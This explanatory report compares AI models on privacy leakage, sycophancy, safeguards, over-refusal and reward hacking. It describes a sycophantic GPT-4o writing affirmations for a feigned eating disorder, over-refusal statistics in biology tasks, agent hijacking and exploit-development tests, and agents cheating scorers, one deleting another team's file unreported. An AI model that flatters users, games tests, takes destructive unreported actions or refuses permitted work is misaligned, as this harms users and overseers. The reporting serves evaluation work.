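*TRUSTLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four diffusion language models, which fill in a whole answer over several passes and need not write from left to right. Each model was told to act as a database manager and then asked for private information, in 500 cases. When the models were asked directly, the leakage rate ranged from 31% for Dream to 55% for LLaDA 1.5. The same models gave harmful answers to at most 3% of dangerous requests, so a buyer who tested only for dangerous help would have missed the privacy problem.

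The order in which the models filled in their answers also affected leakage, which averaged 23% across the four models when they worked from right to left and 54% when they worked in random order. The weights were the same in both cases, so a software setting alone can change how much a model leaks. The four models are not matched on accuracy, and lower leakage is an improvement only if the answers remain useful.

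*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that scores mental-health assistants separately on knowledge and privacy. Its knowledge questions come from the US medical licensing exam, and its privacy tests check whether a model discloses confidential information. None of the 12 models tested did well on all eight of the benchmark's dimensions, and even GPT-5.1 was inconsistent. The models range from general chatbots to ones specialized in mental health, so they are not a matched set.

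Tools create a further risk, because an assistant that reads emails or web pages also reads any instructions that strangers have put in them. In a benchmark of spoken assistants, Wang and colleagues found that models were much less likely to refuse an unsafe instruction in a tool's output than one from the user. The benchmark covered unsafe actions in general and did not separately measure how often models leaked private information.

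### Assistants that listen

In Wang and colleagues' most direct test of contextual integrity, a shared voice assistant had access to one user's secret, and either that user or an impostor asked for it. The correct behavior was to reveal the secret only to its owner. All 586 items used recordings of real people.

Gemini 3 Pro did best, making the right decision in 77.2% of the English cases, but it leaked the secret to impostors about 36% of the time. If owners and impostors asked equally often, it answered owners correctly about 90% of the time (2 × 77.2 − 64 ≈ 90), so it was much better at answering owners than at refusing impostors. Most of the open models scored about 50%, the same as an assistant that told everyone or no one.

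Some of these failures may occur because models can't tell voices apart, but models can also fail to act on voices they detect. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a user asked for advice on a sensitive subject while other people talked in the background. GPT-4o-Audio detected the background voices in 57.5% of cases when asked about them, but it warned the user or held back in only 8.3%. Gemini 3 Pro warned the user or held back in 94.3%.

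The table compares four systems on this task and two others. In one, the user spoke a credential, such as an account number, and asked the assistant to repeat, format or save it. In the other, the request involved a personal secret, such as a health problem, that the assistant should not pass on. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | Restated a credential | Passed on a personal secret | Answered with others listening, no warning |
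|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.7% | 37.3% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.8% | 69.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 60.9% | 14.7% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 69.5% | 37.1% | 85.5% |

GPT-4o-Audio did best on the first two tasks and worst on the third, so a single privacy score would depend on how much each task counted. Because the systems are not matched on accuracy, comparing one system's results on text and speech is more informative than comparing different systems. When Gemini 3 Pro received the credential requests as text, it restated the credential in 23.9% of cases, less than a third of its rate for speech. Qwen3-Omni's rate hardly changed between text and speech.

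Recognizing sensitive information did not prevent the models from leaking it. Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified credentials in 98.0% of clear English recordings but restated them in 88.8%. It would score almost perfectly on a test of recognition alone. Gemini 3 Pro recognized personal secrets in 72.5% of its Chinese recordings, yet passed on 68.0% of them, compared with 22.3% in English. The researchers wrote the Chinese and English items separately, so differences between the items may explain some of that gap.

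Contextual integrity itself supports an objection to the credential results, because Wang and colleagues count every restatement of a credential as a leak. Someone who reads out an account number may want to hear it back to check it, and if nobody else is in the room, repeating it breaks no norm. The impostor test does not have this problem, since nobody would want an assistant to give their secret to a stranger.

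Speech also reveals things the user never said. Wang and colleagues played voice clips to the models and asked about the speakers' personal attributes, including income. Gemini 3 Flash guessed the income category correctly 51.7% of the time, against a baseline of 33.3%. On this task, a more accurate model is a greater threat to privacy unless it refuses to answer. GPT-4o-Audio refused 44.7% of the questions, while Qwen3-Omni refused fewer than 1%.

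## The GPT-4o update that users liked in tests and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their own interests. The update had done well in the company's evaluations. People may welcome an answer that flatters them, and the users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it.

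OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday the company knew the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, soon after the withdrawal, and a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

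According to OpenAI, the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case reported by Bloomberg, in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

OpenAI gave no benchmark scores for GPT-4o before or after the update, so it is unclear how closely the two versions matched in accuracy. It said only that its offline evaluations, which cover areas such as math, coding and chat, generally looked good.

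### How several improvements combined into a flaw

The reward in reinforcement learning combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

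An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, the candid answer leads by

(1 − *w*)(0.8 − 0.6) − *w*(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2 − 0.6*w*.

The candid answer therefore wins as long as *w* is below one third. If developers separately test two changes that each raise *w* from 0 to 0.2, neither does visible harm. Together, the changes raise *w* to 0.4, and training favors flattery.

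OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, and it does not report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared. It calls the explanation an early assessment.

### Why the release tests missed it

OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the pre-release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Expert testers also talk to each new model, and some said this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

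The company also ran an A/B test, in which a developer gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Such a test is poor at detecting sycophancy because it measures much the same thing that the new reward signal encouraged. If people tend to approve of flattery, a more flattering model will receive more reward in training and then do better in the test.

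OpenAI released the update because its test results were favorable, even though a few testers were uneasy about it. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely.

Users liked the model in the test but complained about it within days. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, and praise that is pleasant once may become tiresome or suspicious when every idea receives it. An average over users can also look good even if a few of them are seriously harmed.

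### Four versions of one model with similar exam scores

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared versions much more closely matched in accuracy by running a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, under different system prompts. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. Two sycophantic versions had instructions to agree and validate, one mildly and the other even if that made its answers less accurate. The default version had no such instructions.

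All four models took MMLU-Pro. They also answered TruthfulQA questions, and a simulated user then repeatedly argued for a different answer. In another test, the researchers gave the models 1,591 personal conflicts, each described once from each side, and counted how often a model told both parties that they were not at fault.

| Version | MMLU-Pro | Right after pushback | Sided with both parties |
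|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.02% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Default | 54.33% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.62% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.55% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The two sycophantic versions differ by 0.07 points on MMLU-Pro, yet the milder one was right about five times as often after pushback. The strongly sycophantic version followed an instruction that companies are unlikely to give, so its 8.7% doesn't estimate how any commercial product would perform. But it shows that a model can keep its benchmark score while giving mostly wrong answers to users who argue with it. The default version is more worrying in practice because it ended up wrong on about 40% of the questions without being told to please the user.

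Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the four versions. The objective version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default. Ordinary post-training may already make a model so agreeable that further agreement does little to raise its ratings. For example, when users said they liked a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematical work, the default version's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons with a clear difference, compared with 65% for the objective version.

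Another 198 people each used one of the versions to get feedback on emails they had written. A language model rated the final emails about equally good in all four groups, so the objective version's candor made it somewhat less popular without measurably improving the writing. The task may have been too easy for good feedback to matter.

These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The policy questions had no right answer, and the prompts changed the model's warmth as well as its readiness to agree. Participants may have disliked how the objective version disagreed with them rather than the disagreement itself.

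### What agreement does to the people who receive it

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined what happens after the conversation. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

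In the main experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. The endorsing model agreed with users about as often as leading commercial systems do. Afterwards, people who had talked to it rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

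In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Those who believed a person had written the reply thought more highly of it than those who knew it came from an AI, but it affected both groups' judgments about equally. Labeling a response as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people much from its influence. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsing one.

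Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. This omission weakens the design, because the difference between the groups could come from the criticism as much as from the flattery.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral model, and their results are milder. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no worse at taking that person's perspective, than one with the neutral model. This suggests that criticism explains part of what Cheng and colleagues observed, although the researchers asked participants different questions in the two studies.

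Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study in which 1,364 people either discussed personal problems with an assigned version of GPT-4o or used no AI. By the end, people assigned the sycophantic version were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social lives than those assigned the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also more inclined to take personal problems to the AI, which reduced the preference for friends and family over the AI as a source of advice by 0.37 points. The groups did not differ in intellectual humility or in how much time they spent with other people. These effects are small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether they would grow or fade.

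### Should users' preferences decide?

When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging models without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. This makes it difficult to judge a model by user acceptance, because users may prefer the model that serves them worse.

One reply is that the choice belongs to the user, and that someone who wants comfort after a bad day and gets it has not been cheated. People who chose the sycophantic model seem to have known what they were choosing, since they mostly said that it understood them best and were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

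Many participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described the endorsing model as "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. They could hardly have approved of a bias they had not noticed. The model also affects the friend who never receives an apology, but that friend cannot rate the conversation. A high rating is good evidence that a model is acceptable only if users understand how it behaves and bear the consequences themselves.

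Cheng and colleagues worry that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy, since it brings users back. The April withdrawal partly counters this concern, because OpenAI acted quickly once the flattery was obvious. Milder sycophancy produces fewer complaints and puts less pressure on a developer to act.

### A better model that many users rejected

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. GPT-5 was clearly the more capable model, so this is not a comparison of two models with similar accuracy. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's when both could search the web. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the rate of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied.

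According to the GPT-5 system card, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI was now using reinforcement learning, which had contributed to the problem in April, as part of the remedy. *GPT-5s Are Alive* also warns that if developers penalize obvious flattery while still rewarding whatever pleases users, a model may learn to flatter more subtly.

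Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from nine days in August. In about 27% of them, users expressed an attachment to GPT-4o, often as a companion, and in 13% they described depending on it for work. A creative professional called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business." Some users were angry that OpenAI had not let them choose. One user who disliked GPT-5's manner wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

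These posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people objected but not how many did. When OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Even that small a share of 500 million people would be half a million.

The protesters probably missed more than flattery. The GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in August differed from the version it had withdrawn in April. OpenAI says users wanted time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Users quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic."

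A reply can be warm without being sycophantic, just as a friend can be kind while telling someone that they are wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested this by writing some replies in a warm, human style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. The style did not significantly affect whether participants thought they were in the right, but whether a reply endorsed them did. A developer should therefore be able to keep a friendly tone without the harmful agreement. OpenAI says that it gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality in response to the protests. Its *Model Release Notes* for the later GPT-5.3 Instant described problems of tone and conversational flow as ones that "don't always show up in benchmarks."

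OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) counts 641 days of availability, 451 of them as the default model. Wu collected 61,846 posts from the campaign and found that it concerned more than access to the model. For instance, OpenAI had confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. This may have protected some vulnerable people, but users could not count on getting the model they had picked.

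The campaign was still going in October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Some supporters no longer asked OpenAI to keep running GPT-4o, but to publish its weights.

### Trust, trustworthiness and updates

Ratings measure only users' willingness to rely on a model (trust), not how reliable the model is (trustworthiness). Participants in Naveed and Fain's study trusted the objective version less than the default, although it was much better at sticking to a correct answer under pressure.

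Trust is most useful when people rely on a model where it does well and check its work elsewhere. An update can disrupt this pattern even if it makes the model more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, using classifiers from before the era of chatbots.

Suppose a model handles 100 insurance claims and gets the 80 routine ones right and the 20 unusual ones wrong. An experienced clerk who has learned this accepts the model's decisions on routine claims and decides the unusual ones herself, getting 18 of the 20 right. Together they get 98 claims right, although the model's accuracy alone is only 80%.

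An update then raises the model's accuracy to 90%. It now gets all the unusual claims right but makes ten errors among the routine ones. If the clerk keeps working as before, she and the model get 70 + 18 = 88 claims right, down from 98 before the update. Once she learns to accept its decisions on unusual claims too, the total rises to 90. It stays below 98 because she cannot tell which routine claims the new model gets wrong.

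Bansal and colleagues measure the *compatibility* of an update as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. In the example, this is 70/80, or 87.5%. Answers that change from wrong to right raise accuracy but do not affect compatibility. Bansal and colleagues also propose a training method that penalizes new errors, so a developer can trade a little accuracy for an update that disturbs users less.

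The #Keep4o posts about disrupted work fit this account but are weak evidence for it, because Lai studied what people said and did not measure whether their work got worse. The compatibility score is also harder to apply to a chatbot than to a classifier. It requires cases with right answers, and many of GPT-4o's users valued its tone or its help with brainstorming, where there is no single right answer.

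An incompatible update can cause software built on GPT-4o to fail. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will stop offering the model to developers on January 14, 2027, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Luna costs less per token, but it reasons before answering by default, which can slow responses and break older website plugins. OpenAI gave developers three months to prepare, although its policy is to give at least six for such a change.

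## GLM-5.2 and American models: similar science scores, different safeguards

A person who gets help breaking into a hospital's network may rate that help highly, even though it could harm patients. Developers therefore add safeguards to keep models from giving harmful help, and these can differ greatly between models with similar scientific knowledge.

In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, which means that anyone can download, run and change the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, completed its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. CAISI found that the model scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 GPQA questions that experts answer correctly and most non-experts get wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, or one fewer correct answer. But GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology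 questions at a much higher rate than the American models, and it never refused a task that involved developing a software attack over many steps.

### How well the models match

The table compares GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8 and the older Opus 4.6. CAISI (2026) published the Opus 4.6 scores in May, in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
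|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4% | 91% | 90.9% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5% | 72% | 79.5% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5% | 95% | 97.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3% | 79% | 87.1% |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7% | 60% | 60.7% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (cybersecurity) | 39.3% | 46% | 48.4% |

GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench, far more than chance would explain. PortBench asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and CAISI runs hidden checks on the result. Because the benchmark is unpublished, developers are unlikely to have trained on its tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models fix reported faults in real software, GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.6 by only 4 points, compared with 18 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 may have trained on the public tasks, which could explain some of the difference,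 though the two benchmarks also test different skills.

GPQA Diamond is a weak basis for matching models because leading models now answer nearly all of its questions correctly. The five models in the assessment scored between 90.4% and 95.5% on it, but between 41.7% and 80.1% on PortBench. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy evaluation. Mathematics scores also depend on the prompt. CAISI used wording that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

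CAISI also combines its benchmarks into one estimate of capability, using a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of success is then

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + exp(δⱼ − θᵢ)),

and the estimates are the values that best fit all the results. On the published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In the May evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 points and Opus 4.6 had 999, although they scored 90% and 91% on GPQA Diamond. A lead of 199 points multiplies the odds by about 3.1. If DeepSeek has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should therefore solve it about three times in four.

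By this estimate, GLM-5.2 is about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But the safeguard tests did not include GPT-5.2. The American models they covered were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. Of these four, Opus 4.6 is the closest match to GLM-5.2, though it is clearly better at programming. CAISI rates the two models' cyber capability as similar, and their scores on both science tests are within three points of each other.

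### What GLM-5.2 refused and what it did

In one test, CAISI sent the models 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, with or without publicly known wording designed to defeat refusals.

In another test, models worked as agents on ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 never refused, in runs of up to 300 messages per task. The tasks were not framed as openly malicious, and security professionals do similar work to find out how serious a flaw is. GLM-5.2's safeguards seem to respond much more to a stated malicious purpose than to the work itself.

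The harm a compliant model can do also depends on its skill. On the full benchmark of 41 flaws, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible steps toward a complete attack, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the models answered and how fully, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

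GLM-5.2 did well against agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in what an agent reads. The researchers chose from 31 publicly available attacks, using the most effective one for each model and situation, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. They then used an automated system to keep inventing new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models but fewer than the American models. This second test is narrower evidence because it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

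CAISI is an American agency comparing a Chinese product with American ones, and outsiders cannot rerun its private tests. But some of its findings favor GLM-5.2, which makes simple national bias less likely.

### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Developers build safeguards at two levels. Model-level safeguards are refusals that a model learns in post-training, and they are part of its weights. System-level safeguards are filters around the model, often separate classifiers that check requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user.

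A company that sells access to a closed model controls both the model's refusals and the filters around it. With open weights, whoever runs the model decides whether to add filters and can retrain it so that it no longer refuses. CAISI therefore treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

The safeguard tests compared the American models with their filters on, as the public gets them, to GLM-5.2 run from downloaded weights with no filters added. The results fairly show what each would do for someone who signs up for an American model or downloads GLM-5.2. But the gap in biology could come from the American companies' filters, from how they trained their models, or from both, and only testing those models with and without the filters could separate these causes. The results also don't show how GLM-5.2 behaves on Z.ai's own service, which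 CAISI did not test.

For the capability tests, the researchers turned off the system-level filters on Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview to measure what the American models could do at their best. Opus 4.8 therefore scored 90.9% on GPQA Diamond without the filters it had when it declined the biology questions. It might score lower with them on, since they could block some of the chemistry or biology questions.

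Training alone can produce large differences. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) describes a December test in which Arena, a company that ranks AI models, ran 15 open-weight models as agents. Arena selected 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one to every model five times, in an environment with no internet access. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs, while MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2%. Openness cannot explain this twelvefold difference, since all the models have open weights, but Arena did not match them on accuracy.

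Arena's results also show that an agent can refuse too late. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after it had taken some action. Models that began by using a tool went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began by replying in words.

### Refusing too much

CAISI's safeguard tests contained no harmless requests for comparison, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score, even though it would be useless to a biologist. Refusing legitimate requests, known as over-refusal, can make a model as unacceptable to some users as a lack of safeguards makes it to others.

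LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested models on routine research tasks and tasks built to resemble threats. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the simulated threats, depending on the model and the software around it. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most on both kinds of task. In most setups, most refusals came from the provider's service rather than the model. OpenAI's service blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5. LatchBio makes software for biotech companies, so it has a commercial interest in models that refuse less.

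Even a fairly accurate filter will mostly stop legitimate users if malicious requests are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 biology requests are malicious, and a filter blocks nine of those and 5% of the rest. It then blocks about 500 legitimate requests, or 98% of everything it stops. If a harmful answer does *k* times as much damage as a needless refusal, the filter is worth having when

9*k* > 500, that is, when *k* > 56 or so.

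Almost anyone would accept that drawback to keep a model from helping with a dangerous pathogen, but many people would not accept it for ordinary questions about software flaws, which defenders ask all the time.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards need not block much legitimate research. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the models that best refused dangerous questions did worse on permitted ones. But most of the questions they wrongly refused were close to dangerous topics, and few concerned plainly harmless biology. SecureBio concludes that the trade-off is "real but bounded" and that a clearer line between dangerous and harmless knowledge could reduce it. LatchBio's results suggest a more severe trade-off, perhaps because LatchBio had agents carry out whole research tasks.

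In a separate analysis, LatchBio found that xAI's Grok 4.6 detected malicious intent well and did not wrongly refuse any harmless task. Its refusals came mainly from the model itself. In other areas of biology, it performed about as well as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Models with similar biology skills can therefore differ in how much legitimate work they refuse, as well as in how much dangerous help they give.

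A model can also be trained to respond in ways that fall between answering fully and refusing. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. The user could be planning a holiday display or building a bomb, and the question alone isn't enough to tell. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as it safely can in such cases, considering what the answer contains as well as what the user seems to want. OpenAI reports that this made the model safer and more helpful than training it simply to refuse.

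### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

An index that Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026 combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusing harmful requests (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Both kinds of request concern the same types of harm, so a model cannot score well by simply refusing requests that contain alarming words. One of the index's five tests is Scale Labs' FORTRESS, which pairs every malicious prompt with a harmless counterpart.

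A combined score can hide a large difference, just as accuracy can. For example, a weighted average might count refusing harmful requests for two thirds and answering harmless ones for one third (weights invented for this example). A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 86.7, and so would a model that refuses 85% and answers 90%. But the second model would help with three times as many harmful requests as the first and turn away a third as many legitimate users. A public chatbot for teenagers and a security company's internal tool should probably use different models.

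Artificial Analysis also plots the Safety Index against its Intelligence Index. The Intelligence Index combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, so it is a broader basis for matching models than GPQA Diamond alone. If one model sits directly above another on this chart, the two are about equally capable but the upper one has the better safety score. A second chart replaces the safety score with the refusal rate, so readers can check whether a model scored well on safety by refusing many requests.

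The vertical gaps need to be interpreted as carefully as CAISI's comparison. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and open-weight models on its own machines without filters. This setup approximates what a determined person could get from each model, but filters may account for part of any gap between an open and a closed model.

The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. It also leaves out sycophancy and deception, which are among the topics Artificial Analysis plans to add later. A model could therefore lead the index and still rank job applicants unfairly, reveal one user's secret to another or flatter people who are in the wrong.

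### The case for open weights

Besides GLM-5.2's weaker safeguards in biology, a buyer would also weigh the benefits of open weights. In 2024, a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA found that open weights let more people take part in AI research, including those with few resources, and reduce the power of a few large companies. They also let users keep their data to themselves. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send patient records to an AI company, so it avoids a privacy risk that the company's safeguards couldn't entirely remove.

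Cost is another attraction. In May, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability and price. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. These figures use the developers' own prices, so a company that runs the model itself would pay a different amount.

Open weights also let users decide whether their model changes. Anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep it, an option users did not have when they lost GPT-4o. A laboratory whose routine work keeps triggering a commercial model's filter can switch to an open-weight model and set its own rules.

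The same permanence is the main objection to open weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts that they have benefits, including for safety research, but points out that a developer cannot recall a released model and that others can remove its safeguards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks built for testing cyberattacks. Kimi refused none of the tasks, yet its compliance rate in Arena's test was 8.4%, the second lowest. Like GLM-5.2, Kimi shows that a model that refuses most plainly harmful requests may still carry out a technical attack if the task doesn't sound malicious.

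Supporters of open weights can reply that these models trail the best closed ones, so they add less danger than their abilities alone suggest. In July, AISI put the lag in cyber capability at four to seven months. That gives organizations some time to prepare, but whether it is enough depends on how quickly they can fix their systems. A company that adopts GLM-5.2 can add filters for its own users, but it can't control how others use their copies.

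## Agents that finish tasks by cheating

A model can do damage even when the request is harmless. The risk is greatest with agents, which are models that act through tools, such as by running commands or editing files. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of software files that several teams share. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A scorer that checked only the free space would have recorded a success.

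Agents that cheat to finish a task are reward hacking, which means meeting the task's scoring rule without doing the task as intended. They can tamper with the scorer, or write a program that works only on the cases the scorer checks. For example, if a user asks for a program that sorts any list of numbers and the scorer tries it on three lists, an agent could pass by storing the three correct answers and sorting nothing. Agents often cheat in this way, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

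An agent's success rate can include tasks it passed by cheating. An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks properly has the same 80% success rate as one that completes 60 properly and passes 20 more by cheating. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight kinds of flaw that recur in agent benchmarks and make such cheating possible.

### Cheating rates for similarly capable models

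The build-cache test is part of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how leading models behave on 17 safety benchmarks. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched the tracker on December 1, 2026. The tracker's reward hacking benchmark tests agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and runs each variant of a scenario five times. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table shows eight of the 20 models tested.

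| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The 62-point gap in cheating between the two ends of the table separates a leading model from a much weaker one. Artificial Analysis put Gemini 3.8 Flash 12 points below Gemini 4 Argon on the September version of its Intelligence Index, and the current version puts Argon about 12 points below GPT-6.2 Astra.

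The next table pairs other models that are much closer in capability, with each pair within two points on the current index. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Nobody set this margin before the scores came out, so the pairs are weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

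| Pair | Capability | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | about 62 and 61 | 0.8% and 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon | 59 and 61 | 4.1% and 8.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 | 57 and 59 | 1.1% and 4.1% |

Neon cheated ten times as often as Astra, although their capability scores are almost the same. Out of 1,000 tasks like those in the test, Neon would cheat on about 80 and Astra on about 8. Everyday work probably offers fewer chances to cheat, so both numbers would be lower there.

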